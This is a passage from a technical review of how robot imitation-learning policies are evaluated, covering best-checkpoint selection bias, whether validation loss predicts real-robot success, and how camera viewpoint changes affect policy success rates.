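| 10 | 81% | 53% |
| 50 | 66% | 55% |
| 200 | 61% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 59% | 59% |

With 10 rollouts per test, less than a tenth of the apparent gain is real. With more rollouts, the reported score falls and the chosen policy improves. An evaluator can estimate $\tau^2$ from the tests run after training has levelled off, using the same subtraction as for the seed variance, provided each test used fresh starting states.

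In experiments outside robotics, luck often accounts for most of the gain from picking the best checkpoint. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 fine-tuning runs of language models. Across these runs, the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half of the test questions beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half and by 0.05 points on the other. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained two policies to land a simulated spacecraft and took the best of 20 checkpoints for each. The average game scores were 217 and 193 on the episodes used for choosing, but 190 and 184 on 100 new episodes, and they withdrew an earlier claim that one method beat the other.

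A good stopping point may help robot policies more than it helps these language models. In the runs Chang and colleagues studied, the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 points, while the success rates of robot policies can swing by tens of points.

### How large the effect is in published results

The clearest evidence comes from Chi and colleagues, who published two scores for each method. The table shows success rates in per cent for policies with state input, with the best score before the slash and the mean of the last ten checkpoints after it.

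| Dataset | BC-RNN | Diffusion Policy, convolutional | Diffusion Policy, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, mixed skill | 86 / 59 | 97 / 82 | 95 / 81 |
| Transport, skilled | 76 / 47 | 94 / 82 | 100 / 84 |
| Transport, mixed skill | 62 / 20 | 68 / 46 | 62 / 35 |
| Tool Hang, skilled | 67 / 31 | 50 / 30 | 100 / 87 |
| Average of all nine robomimic datasets | 87 / 66 | 90 / 80 | 95 / 86 |

BC-RNN compares better with Diffusion Policy on best-checkpoint scores than on the mean of the last ten checkpoints. On Tool Hang, it leads the convolutional version of Diffusion Policy by 17 points on best scores but by one point on last-ten means. On Transport with mixed-skill demonstrations, it ties with the transformer version at 62% on best scores but trails by 15 points on last-ten means. Over all nine datasets, the convolutional version leads BC-RNN by only 3 points on best scores but by 14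 on last-ten means.

Luck can't fully explain every gap between the paired scores. It adds at most the expected largest error in the series, which is about 26 points for 90 tests of 22 rollouts. BC-RNN's gap on mixed-skill Transport is 42 points, so at least 16 points must be real, and some checkpoints were much better than the last ten. The convolutional policy's 20-point gap on Tool Hang could be entirely luck. An unchanging policy with a true success rate of 30% would get a best score of about 55% from 90 independent tests, which is higher than the 50% Chi and colleagues recorded.

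Testing each checkpoint on more episodes gives smaller gaps. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGym 2.0*, trained several methods three times each on household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. They ran 100 episodes for each of about 20 checkpoints and compared each run's best score with the mean score of its last five checkpoints. Over nine tasks, the best score was higher by 6.1 points for ACT and by 5.5 for Diffusion Policy. On closing a drawer, where both succeed almost every time, the differences were 0.2 and 0.0.

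Luck could account for about 9 points at most in these tests. Both methods have a gap of 12.4 points on loading cups into a dishwasher, so their late checkpoints were probably a little worse than earlier ones on that task. ACT's gap on reaching for two targets at once is only 3.1 points, although the formula for independent tests predicts a bias of about 8.5. The gap may be smaller because Zhang and colleagues test every checkpoint from the same 100 starting states, which makes the scores correlated. The earliest checkpoints may also have been too weak to get the highest score.

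The rule also changes a ranking in their results. On moving a plate between racks, ACT scores higher than Diffusion Policy on best checkpoints (70.0% to 67.3%) but lower on last-five means (60.1% to 61.7%). Neither gap is large enough to settle which policy is better. DEAS, which learns from the same demonstrations by reinforcement learning, peaked at 97% on closing the dishwasher and averaged 27% over its last five checkpoints, a drop that comes far more from real decline than from luck in the best score.

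Some researchers average several of the highest test scores instead of taking the best one. *SOAR* (2026), a paper on generating robot actions in a single step, averages the five highest for each seed. With 15 independent tests of 50 rollouts each, this would raise a true success rate of 50% to about 57%, compared with 62% for the single best. On the Adroit tasks, the policy scored 79.8% by this rule, while its final checkpoints scored 77.1% on separate episodes.

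On MetaWorld, the same rule probably lowered some scores. Each run was tested only five times, so the "five highest" scores included the first, from early in training. On the six hard MetaWorld tasks, the policy scored 63.5% by the top-five rule, but its final checkpoints scored 77.8% on fresh episodes, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points between seeds. The rule can therefore favour long runs over short ones within the same paper.

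### A 10-point gain that became a 1-point loss

*CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a policy learns better from selected demonstrations than from all of them. On the Square task, training on only the shortest 225 of 300 demonstrations from people of mixed skill raised Diffusion Policy's success rate from 76.7% to 86.7%. The study scored each of three training runs by its best checkpoint, with 50 rollouts per test.

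They then tested the final checkpoints from the same three training seeds, with 200 rollouts each and the same evaluation seed throughout. Diffusion Policy now succeeded in 80.5% of rollouts when trained on all demonstrations and 79.5% when trained on the selected ones. For BC-RNN, the selection's gain of 6.7 points likewise became a loss of 1.0 point. The 95% intervals for these differences run from −5 to +3 points for Diffusion Policy and from −19 to +17 for BC-RNN, so the results don't rule out a small benefit or harm from the selection.

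Reporting the best checkpoint probably explains only part of the reversal. Xu and colleagues changed the checkpoint rule, the number of rollouts and the evaluation seed together, and they say they didn't isolate the effects. With all the demonstrations, Diffusion Policy scored 76.7% by its best test and 80.5% by its final checkpoint. This suggests that the checkpoint rule wasn't the only cause, because within one series of tests the best score can't be lower than the last. The original starting states may have been harder, or the original test results unlucky. BC-RNN's scores fell by 9 and 16 points, as one would expect from dropping a maximum.

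Papers on selecting demonstrations use different rules for scoring checkpoints. According to Xu and colleagues, the FAKTUAL paper reports the best of 20 checkpoints, each tested with 50 rollouts, while the CUPID paper reports the average of the last ten. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 50% across all checkpoints, its expected score would be 63% under FAKTUAL's rule and 50% under CUPID's.

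Reporting the best checkpoint has also inflated scores in reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues examined CURL, an algorithm for learning Atari games from little play. Its published score was the best of ten evaluations during training. CURL had appeared to beat its baseline, DER, but when they scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL.

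### What to report instead

Evaluators can avoid the bias by fixing the checkpoint in advance, averaging over several late checkpoints, or choosing the checkpoint on one set of starting states and testing it on another. The table compares what each method requires for a training run with 40 checkpoints.

| Reported score | What it estimates | Rollouts per run |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 40 tests | No policy's success rate, and too high on average | 40 × 50 = 2,000 |
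| Final checkpoint | Success rate of the policy at the end of training | 200 |
| Mean of the last ten checkpoints | Average success rate late in training | 10 × 20 = 200 |
| Best of 40 tests, then a re-test on new starting states | Success rate of the checkpoint that the selection picks | 2,000 + 200 = 2,200 |

Evaluating the final checkpoint is the simplest choice and takes the least time on a physical robot. It also matches what a person gets by training to the end and installing the result. However, the last checkpoint may happen to be a bad one. If the true success rates of late checkpoints have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 50%, the final checkpoint's score over 200 rollouts estimates that average with a standard error of about 6 points.

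Spreading the same 200 rollouts over the last ten checkpoints, with fresh starting states for each, cuts that error to about 4 points. The mean success rate across those checkpoints is therefore better for comparing recipes, though no single checkpoint need have that rate. The mean is also too low for a recipe that is still improving, so the evaluator should check that success has levelled off before the first of the ten checkpoints.

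Choosing a checkpoint on one set of starting states and testing it on another gives a fair estimate for that specific policy, and counts any real gain from stopping early towards the recipe's score. The evaluator should reserve the test states before training starts and not use them until the choice is final. Picking another checkpoint because the first did badly on the test states brings the bias back. In the example above, the re-test adds only a tenth to the number of rollouts run during training. Running the last checkpoint from training on the same reserved states takes another 200 rollouts and shows how much the selection helped. With several training seeds, the evaluator repeats the choice and the re-test for each run and averages the re-test scores.

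Selecting a checkpoint may achieve little. When Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints on validation questions and tested them on separate ones, the chosen checkpoints were no more accurate than the final ones, within an uncertainty of about a quarter of a point.

If a paper gives only best scores, readers need the number of tests and the rollouts per test to judge them. With the score from every test, they can also run a rough check by taking the maximum over every second test, then every fourth. If the maximum keeps falling, the best score depends heavily on the number of tests, either because of luck or because good checkpoints are rare.

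### Recipes that peak early

A common objection to fixed endpoints is that they are unfair to recipes that learn fast and then deteriorate. If one recipe peaks at epoch 35 and another at epoch 200, testing both at epoch 200 favours the slower one. The RoboCasa policy described earlier, which fell from 76% to 40% in 15 epochs, would look mediocre at epoch 50, and DEAS on the dishwasher would look very poor.

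The objection is right that a single shared endpoint can hide a good policy, but training length is part of the recipe, so the evaluator can tune it like any other setting. For example, the evaluator can train a few pilot runs, find the length at which average success peaks, and fix that length before training new runs with new seeds. Scoring only the new runs keeps the luck of the pilot runs out of the result. A recipe that reliably peaks at epoch 35 keeps its advantage, while one that peaks at a different epoch in every run loses most of it, as it would for anyone who trained it without testing every checkpoint. If a simulator is available, selecting a checkpoint on one set of starting states and re-testing it on another works for both kinds of recipe.

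Without a simulator, finding the best checkpoint requires rollouts on the robot. Testing 20 checkpoints with 10 rollouts each takes 200 rollouts per training run and, according to the earlier table, would select a checkpoint only slightly better than average. Chi and colleagues raise this problem for implicit behaviour cloning (IBC), an older method whose success rate oscillates during training. Its developers tested every checkpoint and reported the best. On real hardware, this would require testing many policies. Unless held-out demonstrations can identify a good checkpoint, a training method that needs this search is worse in practice than its best score suggests. The final checkpoint's score or the average over late checkpoints reflects that.

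### When the best checkpoint is a fair upper bound

A paper can fairly report the best score as an estimate of what the recipe could reach with ideal checkpoint selection. *WireCraft* (2026), a simulated benchmark for handling cables, does this. Its policies have to bring a connector to a socket and insert it. The benchmark keeps the three checkpoints that reached the socket most often during training, and reports how often they reached it and inserted the connector. The paper calls these figures optimistic because it chose the checkpoints using the evaluation rollouts themselves.

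Agarwal and colleagues argue that running an algorithm several times and keeping the best result is itself a new algorithm, and that a single run of it is not enough to measure its performance. They are replying to a defence people sometimes give for reporting a maximum, which is that they would pick the best run in practice. For checkpoints, the argument means repeating both training and selection with several seeds, then scoring each selected checkpoint on starting states not used for selection. The resources the method needs include the rollouts used for selection.

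Reporting the best checkpoint does little harm to a comparison if it inflates both methods' scores by a small and similar amount. This is true of the comparison by Lee and colleagues, who used the same best-of-five rule for every method. On one version of the Square task, their policy scored 24.4% and plain BC with the same camera information scored 13.4%. Luck could have added about 3.5 points to the higher score and 2.8 to the lower, so it accounts for less than one point of the 11-point lead.

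The best checkpoint's score is too high on average, so a low one is useful evidence against a method. Chi and colleagues list a best score of 0% for IBC with state input on Square, Transport and Tool Hang, so an unlucky choice of checkpoint can't explain those failures. A researcher can also make a strict comparison by setting the rival method's best score against the new method's average over late checkpoints. Diffusion Policy passes this test on Transport with skilled demonstrations, where its two versions average 82% and 84% over their last ten checkpoints and BC-RNN's best score is 76%. It fails on Square with mixed-skill demonstrations, where its last-ten averages are 82% and 81% and BC-RNN's best score is 86%.

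## Can validation loss choose the checkpoint?

An evaluator with a simulator can test every checkpoint and re-test the winner on new starting states, but this takes too long on a physical robot. Cowling's follow-up study, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, covers 70 training runs with ten saved checkpoints each. Testing every checkpoint with ten rollouts would take about 97 hours, allowing up to 30 seconds for each rollout and 20 seconds to put the balls back. A graphics card can compute an ACT checkpoint's error on 25 held-out demonstrations in about three minutes, unattended.

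In ordinary supervised learning, the standard practice is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024) points out that ACT's developers did this on their robots. Most of the evidence since then is against this method.

### What each policy's loss compares

Validation loss is the training objective computed on demonstrations kept out of training, so its meaning depends on the objective. ACT's loss is the average gap between predicted and demonstrated actions. Diffusion Policy trains differently. The program takes a demonstrated chunk of actions $a$, mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$ at a random noise level $k$ to get a corrupted chunk $a_k$, and asks the network $\epsilon_\theta$ to work out the noise from $a_k$ and the observation $o$:

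$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(a_k, k, o) \rVert^2$$

SmolVLA and π0.5 use a closely related method called flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from the corrupted chunk back to the clean one. In a rollout, all three policies start from pure noise and run the network several times to produce an action, but their loss never measures the error in that final action.

To compare the policies, Cowling also ran each one as it runs on the robot and averaged the absolute error of its actions over $N$ held-out frames, the $H$ steps that the robot would execute before planning again, and the six joints. With $a_{nhj}$ for the demonstrated action at frame $n$, step $h$ and joint $j$, and $\hat a_{nhj}$ for the predicted one, the action error is

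$$\frac{1}{6NH}\sum_{n,\,h,\,j}\left|\hat a_{nhj} - a_{nhj}\right|$$

| Policy | What its loss compares | Steps $H$ in the action error |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | Predicted and demonstrated actions | 100 |
| Diffusion Policy | Predicted noise and added noise | 24 |
| SmolVLA and π0.5 | Predicted and true direction back to the demonstrated chunk | 50 |

Action errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts, so a policy that executes 24 steps has an easier test than one that executes 100. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 have directly comparable action errors.

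### The loss bottoms out long before success peaks

Mandlekar and colleagues tested the rule in simulation in 2021, training BC-RNN with exact object positions as input. They held out 30% of the demonstrations instead of their usual 10%, to see whether a larger validation set would make the loss a better guide. On Square, the best checkpoints averaged 80.7% success over three seeds, and the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss averaged 2.7%. On Transport the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. The best scores are maxima and so partly luck, but with the usual 40 tests of 50 rollouts each, luck could explain only about 15 points of the 78-point gap on Square. Validation loss was lowest between epochs 100 and 300 of 2,000, and success kept rising long afterwards, often while the loss rose too.

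The Hugging Face article describes the same test for newer policies. The experimenters trained Diffusion Policy on Push-T, and ACT on a simulated task in which one arm hands a cube to another. They used three seeds for each and re-tested selected checkpoints on 500 episodes.

| Policy and task | Training steps | Success rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, Push-T | 20,000 | 40% | 0.041 |
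| | 50,000 | 63% | 0.097 |
| | 90,000 | 51% | 0.056 |
| ACT, cube transfer | 30,000 | 53% | 0.229 |
| | 70,000 | 60% | 0.224 |
| | 100,000 | 62% | 0.224 |

For Diffusion Policy, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is the worst of the three. ACT's loss did improve along with success, but it fell by only 2% while success rose by 9 points. A change that small is easy to miss, because ACT's held-out action error varied by 4 to 7% between seeds in Cowling's study.

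Cowling's 700 checkpoints suggest why validation loss is misleading for diffusion and flow-matching policies. In all 15 combinations of policy and dataset size, held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, then rose to between two and five times that value. Over the same steps, the error of the generated actions stayed level on small datasets and fell on large ones. Cowling attributes this to memorisation. After long training, the network denoises any corrupted chunk towards actions from the training data. The right action for a held-out frame is not among them, so at many noise levels the network's prediction is confidently wrong and the loss rises. The complete denoising process, however, ends at a training action that suits the situation increasingly well. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run after 10% of its training, when action error was up to 41% higher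 than at the end.

Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, saw similar curves when training policies for a real robot to plug in a network cable with a five-fingered hand. Validation loss reached its minimum within 250 epochs for every kind of policy. It then rose by 12 to 26% for three diffusion policies, more than doubled for flow matching and stayed flat for ACT. They ran only the final checkpoints on the robot, so they don't know how the lowest-loss ones would have performed.

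Action error is a better guide than these losses, but still a weak one. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) trained more than 10,000 policies on nine simulated control tasks, using BC and two methods that also train in the environment. They simulated a researcher who tries 25 hyperparameter settings and keeps the one that looks best by some stand-in for the true score. Choosing by action error gave at least 75% of the demonstrator's score on some tasks. Choosing by how closely the states the policy visited matched those in the demonstrations worked better, and came near the demonstrator's score on average. Comparing states doesn't require judging success, but it does require rollouts, so it saves little time on a physical robot.

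They also used action error to choose between the three methods. This tended to select BC even where another method scored higher, probably because BC is trained to minimise that error.

### 82 checkpoints against 930 real rollouts

Cowling mainly compares policies from separate training runs, rather than checkpoints within one run. The study uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare the held-out action error of 82 final checkpoints with their success across 930 rollouts on the SO-101 arm. The correlation is −1 if lower error always goes with higher success, 0 if the two are unrelated and +1 if lower error always goes with lower success.

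Lower error went with higher success for every kind of policy. But policies trained on more demonstrations have lower error and also succeed more often, so the two would be correlated even if error had no predictive value of its own. To estimate how much correlation dataset size alone would produce, Cowling simulated the rollouts 5,000 times, giving every checkpoint the average success rate for its dataset size. A further test compared only policies trained on the same number of demonstrations.

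| Policy | Checkpoints | Correlation of error and success | Expected from dataset size alone (95% range) | Correlation at equal dataset size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 (−0.95 to −0.82) | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 (−0.80 to −0.13) | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 (−0.78 to −0.42) | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed demonstrations | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 (−0.76 to −0.16) | +0.11 |
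| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed demonstrations | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 (−0.70 to +0.29) | −0.16 |

Dataset size alone accounts for every correlation in the third column. None of the correlations in the last column differs significantly from zero, so held-out error did not reliably predict which seed would do better. For ACT and π0.5 this is weak evidence, because their seeds performed almost equally on the robot and results from ten rollouts per checkpoint are noisy. SmolVLA is a fairer test, because its seeds performed differently on the robot while their held-out errors were almost the same.

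Held-out error ranked different kinds of policy in nearly the reverse order of their success. At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success rate across the five policies in the table was +0.90. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest held-out error in the whole study but succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. The different values of $H$ explain part of this, and five policies in random order would give a correlation this strong, in either direction, about 8% of the time. Error was also a poor guide for the only pair that can be compared fairly. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had nearly equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, but succeeded in 38% and 73% of rollouts.

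Training loss is even worse for comparing dataset sizes. A policy trained on 12 demonstrations can memorise them almost perfectly, so the least capable policies had the lowest training loss.

### The failure that held-out demonstrations cannot contain

Like Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA often failed to start. Its arm never left its rest pose in 47% of rollouts. The held-out demonstrations don't include this failure, because the operator always moved eventually. The closest they come is the idle opening, a median of 2.8 seconds in which the correct action is to hold still, and a policy that never starts gets those frames exactly right. On the robot, the camera image barely changes while the arm rests, so a policy that holds still once will probably do so again.

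Cowling suggests that the length of the predicted chunk affects whether a policy freezes. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds ahead, so for roughly the first second of a typical demonstration, their targets contain no movement. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, and most of its targets include the moment when the arm starts moving. ACT never froze, but neither did π0.5, which predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA, so chunk length can't be the whole explanation.

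The best evidence that the idle frames cause the failure is still the trimming experiment with Diffusion Policy, in which Cowling cut 17% of all frames and left the recipe unchanged. Successes rose from 3 of 110 rollouts to 49 of 150, a gain of 30 percentage points with a 95% interval of 21 to 38. Most of the remaining failures to start came from policies trained on only 12 demonstrations. The held-out scores did not predict the improvement. They were slightly worse for the trimmed policies, although those policies were scored on different frames because Cowling had also cut the openings of the validation demonstrations.

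Cowling tested the trimmed and untrimmed policies on different days. A change in the robot is unlikely to explain the difference, because a new policy trained on untrimmed demonstrations and tested alongside the trimmed ones failed to start in 9 of 10 rollouts. Lighting and weight averaging also affected starting. In brighter light, closer to that of the recordings, five untrimmed checkpoints started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2 of 50. Two untrimmed policies retrained with a running average of their weights started in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for their counterparts without it. Cowling trimmed the demonstrations only for Diffusion Policy, so it is unknown whether trimming would also fix the problem in SmolVLA.

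Action error is more informative once the arm moves. Cowling found that SmolVLA's held-out error had almost no correlation with how often the policy started moving (−0.18), but a strong one with its success in started rollouts (−0.81). At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of its started rollouts and π0.5 in 73%, consistent with their nearly equal errors. The −0.81 needs the same caution as the earlier correlations, because SmolVLA's success after starting also rose with more demonstrations, from 11% with 12 to 71% with 200.

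An offline test might show whether a policy will start moving. Cowling proposes showing each policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet checked whether this predicts which policies start moving on the robot.

### Scoring only the frames that decide the task

Another remedy is to compute the validation error only where precision matters, as *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does. A gripper carrying a bottle can take a high route or a low one, so a large error on the way may be harmless, while a small error as the fingers close can make the grasp fail. An average over all frames mostly reflects the error during carrying.

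A vision-language model watches each held-out video and marks the stretches in which the robot makes contact, aligns something with a target or handles something it could easily drop. The program then treats the predicted actions as the robot would in a rollout, averaging the overlapping chunks from the last eight predictions. It also forgives small differences in timing, by matching each predicted step $p$ to a demonstrated step $q$ at most one step away in the simulated experiments. With $P$ as a set of such matches that keeps the steps in order, the score is

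$$\operatorname*{median}_{t \,\in\, \text{critical frames}}\;\min_{P}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,q)\in P}\lVert \hat a_{t,p} - a_{t,q}\rVert^2$$

Across 27 policies in the TRI LBM Team's simulator, with 240 rollouts each, the critical-interval score had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary squared error over whole demonstrations. Selecting by ordinary error would have chosen a policy that was trained on a fifth of the data and succeeded in 10.8% of rollouts. The best policy, which succeeded in 53.3%, had the best critical-interval score. Most of the improvement comes from the choice of frames, which by itself moves the correlation from −0.61 to −0.78. Shifting the intervals by up to 40% of their length changed little, so they don't need to be marked exactly.

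Only one group of these policies, a single model after 20,000, 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, resembles a choice between checkpoints. Both measures ranked all five correctly, but success rose with each checkpoint, from 7.5% to 27.5%, so taking the last one would have worked as well. A run whose success rate peaks and then declines would be a harder test. Some of the correct picks also depended on very small differences in score. Among policies that differed only in the size of the part that generates actions, the best scored 2.891 and succeeded in 28.7% of rollouts, while another scored 2.893 and succeeded in 22.5%.

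On a real robot the results were mixed. Huang and colleagues ranked four diffusion policies in each of eight settings, which paired each of four tasks with new objects and with new surroundings. In the four settings where the same people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations, the new score ranked all the policies correctly in three, and the ordinary error did so in one. A random ranking would be correct one time in 24. In one of the three, the policy trained on 16 combinations of object and surroundings beat the one trained on 32, so the score reflected more than the amount of training data.

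When different people had recorded the validation demonstrations, the new score was right in one of four settings. On unplugging a charger in new surroundings, the worst of the four policies scored best on both measures. A policy that copies one operator's habits gets a high error on another operator's demonstrations, even if it works well. Huang and colleagues add that the score can be misleading for a policy that solves the task in a way no demonstration shows, and that it suits short tasks better than long ones that need planning.

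The score also excludes idle frames by design. This removes the reward for standing still, but the score still doesn't penalize a policy that never starts moving.

Abbas and colleagues searched much more widely, comparing 67 offline metrics for each checkpoint with about 1,700 real trials. Among 21 checkpoints of one diffusion policy that inserted the connector, validation loss had a correlation of +0.08 with success. Only five metrics passed the researchers' checks, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.80. All five measure how short and smooth the hand's predicted path is, and they are so closely correlated that they amount to one metric. A policy whose predictions jitter tends to hover and misalign at the socket. No metric worked across different kinds of policy. None predicted whether the hand would grasp the connector, perhaps because grasps fail at first contact, which recorded images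 can't reproduce.

### What offline measures are good for

Held-out action error can show whether training has run long enough. In Cowling's runs, ACT came within 2% of its final error after 20,000 to 40,000 of 100,000 steps, so longer training was unlikely to lower it much further. Diffusion Policy with 100 or 200 demonstrations was still improving when training stopped, so its success rates at those sizes might have been higher with longer training. The validation loss of a diffusion or flow-matching policy can't show this, because it rises from the first checkpoint onwards. Held-out action error also reveals broken runs, such as one trained on the wrong list of demonstrations, before anyone tests them on a robot.

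Validation loss can help shortlist policies of the same kind, especially when it is measured only on critical frames, provided the same operators recorded the training and validation demonstrations. An advantage over shortlisting by rollouts is that the later robot tests remain fair, because nobody has used them to choose policies. Using those tests to pick a winner from the shortlist would reintroduce selection bias.

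No result so far justifies using offline error to choose between seeds, between kinds of policy, or between late checkpoints whose errors are nearly equal. Cowling's final checkpoints all had held-out error within 5.3% of the lowest in their runs, but no earlier checkpoint was tested on the robot, so it is unknown whether their success there was equally close to the best. The safest rule for a physical study is to decide in advance to evaluate the final checkpoint, and to use held-out action error to check that training was long enough.

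Holding out demonstrations also leaves fewer for training, which matters when they are scarce. Hussenot and colleagues found little difference between choosing settings by training error and by error on held-out demonstrations, and suggest training on all of them. That advice doesn't apply when comparing policies trained on different numbers of demonstrations, because training error ranks those policies in reverse order.

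Success in a simulator built to look like the real scene may predict real success better than any error measured on recordings. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that SimplerEnv's developers compared six checkpoints on a real robot and found an average correlation of 0.924 between simulated and real success, against 0.308 for action error. However, the action error was measured on training demonstrations, so the comparison probably overstates the simulator's advantage.

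A few real rollouts at several points in training also show which parts of a task the robot can do, and no loss does. In the Hugging Face article, a humanoid robot learned to move a cup and then an apple. At 20,000 steps it could only grasp the cup, at 30,000 it could also put it on the rack, and by 50,000 it could hand over the apple. Scoring rollouts by stage also distinguishes arms that never start from arms that start but miss. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA started in 21 of 40 rollouts and succeeded in 15 of those 21, for an overall success rate of 38%. Held-out error has been able to track only the second kind of figure, success among rollouts that started.

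## What does the camera viewpoint change?

Even a carefully chosen checkpoint can fail when the camera moves. In *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Diffusion Policy on 25 demonstrations of robomimic's can-moving task, filmed by one camera in front of the robot. The policy succeeded in 54% of rollouts with the camera there, but in only 7% with it 15° further left and 5% with it 15° higher. A second policy, trained on five cameras' images of the same 25 demonstrations, succeeded in 68%, 66% and 77% of rollouts from the same three positions, respectively.

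### Three designs that all "vary the viewpoint"

Papers use "camera viewpoint change" to describe three different experiments. Let $p(A \to v)$ be the success rate, when tested from camera view $v$, of a policy trained on demonstrations recorded from the set of views $A$. Let $V$ be the set of views in the demonstrations and $U$ a set of views absent from them.

| Design | Score | Question it answers |
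|---|---|---|
| Matched views | $\operatorname{mean}_{v \in V}\, p(\{v\} \to v)$ | Does a result depend on where the laboratory put its camera? |
| Multiple views | $\operatorname{mean}_{v \in V}\, p(V \to v)$ | Can one policy work from several known cameras? |
| Unseen views | $\operatorname{mean}_{u \in U}\, p(V \to u)$ | Does the policy still work after somebody moves the camera? |

On the can task, the matched-view score at the front camera is 54%, the five-camera policy's multi-view score is 70%, and the single-camera policy's unseen-view score is 6%. Xie and colleagues don't report the number of rollouts or training seeds, so gaps of a few points could be chance, but the fall to 6% almost certainly isn't.

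Matched-view, multi-view and unseen-view scores aren't comparable, because the policies face different problems. With matched views the camera never moves, so the policy can learn a fixed link between positions in the image and movements of the arm. A multi-view policy has to account for the camera's position, but it also gets several images of every demonstrated moment. An unseen-view score depends heavily on how far the test cameras are from the training cameras.

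When evaluators draw the training and test cameras at random from one range, the test falls between multiple and unseen views, because the test positions are new but training cameras surround them. In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) call success in this case robustness and use generalisation for success with cameras outside the range. They measured both with a simulated robot that opens a cabinet door. The score is how far the door opens, as a percentage of the expert's opening, averaged over the best checkpoints of three training runs.

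| How the policy uses camera geometry | Fixed cameras | Random cameras from the training range | Cameras outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags each image patch with its 3D position relative to the robot | 69.1 | 64.4 | 51.4 |
| Uses depth to redraw the scene from standard viewpoints | 59.1 | 52.8 | 45.6 |
| Adds each pixel's line of sight as an input | 63.6 | 39.5 | 29.8 |

The line-of-sight method is 4.5 points ahead of the redrawing method with fixed cameras, a gap that seed noise could explain, but 13 points behind with random cameras. A lab that tested only fixed cameras might have picked the wrong method for a robot whose cameras move.

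### R3M's results by view

Nair and colleagues used the matched-view design. They chose three camera positions in each of their three simulators and trained new policies at each position. An encoder's score at a single view comes from 45 training runs in MetaWorld (five tasks, three dataset sizes and three seeds) but only 18 in Adroit.

The R3M encoder scored highest at every view. CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and MoCo, which was trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, came next. Their order depended on the view, so a laboratory with a single camera could have published either result. Nair and colleagues show the results by view only in a chart, without the numbers, so readers can't work out how much of the change in order is noise between training runs.

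The R3M paper concludes that R3M's advantage doesn't depend on a particular camera viewpoint. Its experiments support this for the nine cameras tested, but they don't show that an R3M policy tolerates a moved camera, because every policy was tested from the same camera that recorded its demonstrations.

### One policy, many cameras

Fixed cameras can hide large differences between methods. *CLASS* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested Diffusion Policy in simulation with a fixed camera and with a moving one. The moving camera started each demonstration and each rollout from a random position and drifted while the robot worked. On the two-armed Aloha task, the program imitated this by slowly rotating the overhead image. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for an ordinary pretrained encoder and for one given an extra training stage, CLASS, which teaches it to treat images alike if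 similar actions follow them.

| Task | Fixed camera, ordinary | Fixed camera, CLASS | Moving camera, ordinary | Moving camera, CLASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 91 | 95 | 21 | 68 |
| Stacking three blocks | 94 | 97 | 61 | 93 |
| Aloha cube transfer | 100 | 99 | 20 | 95 |
| LIBERO-Object | 97 | 99 | 19 | 97 |

The two encoders score within 4 points of each other with a fixed camera, but 32 to 78 points apart with a moving one. Each score is the best of ten tests, but luck adds at most about 11 points to it, which is too little to explain the gap with a moving camera.

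In their real-robot tests, Lee and colleagues put the camera on a tripod, moved it after every demonstration, and placed it at random for each of the 20 test rollouts per task. Diffusion Policy completed the three tasks in 10%, 0% and 5% of rollouts with the ordinary encoder, and in 60%, 65% and 55% with CLASS. Even the CLASS policies did much worse when the camera stood outside the region where it had recorded demonstrations.

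The training cameras matter even if the test camera never moves. In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues always tested from the front but trained on one, three or five views and varied the number of demonstrations. Adding views 15° from the front camera raised success at every dataset size. With 25 demonstrations of the Square task, the rate rose from 26% with one view to about 40% with five. But two additional cameras at 30° left the rate at 26%, and a side and a top camera gave 24%. Xie and colleagues suggest that images from those positions are too different from the front view. A fair comparison of two recipes therefore needs the same training cameras for both, and a demonstration count doesn't fully describe a dataset without the number of cameras.

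### How a static background reveals the camera position

An image shows where an object is relative to the camera, but the arm has to move relative to the robot. If $x_C$ is the object's position in the camera's coordinates, its position in the robot's coordinates is

$$x_R = T_{RC}\,x_C$$

where $T_{RC}$ is the transformation between the two. When the training cameras vary, $T_{RC}$ changes from one demonstration to the next, and the policy has to infer it from the image. The table offers an easy way to do so:

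$$T_{RC} = T_{RT}\,T_{TC}$$

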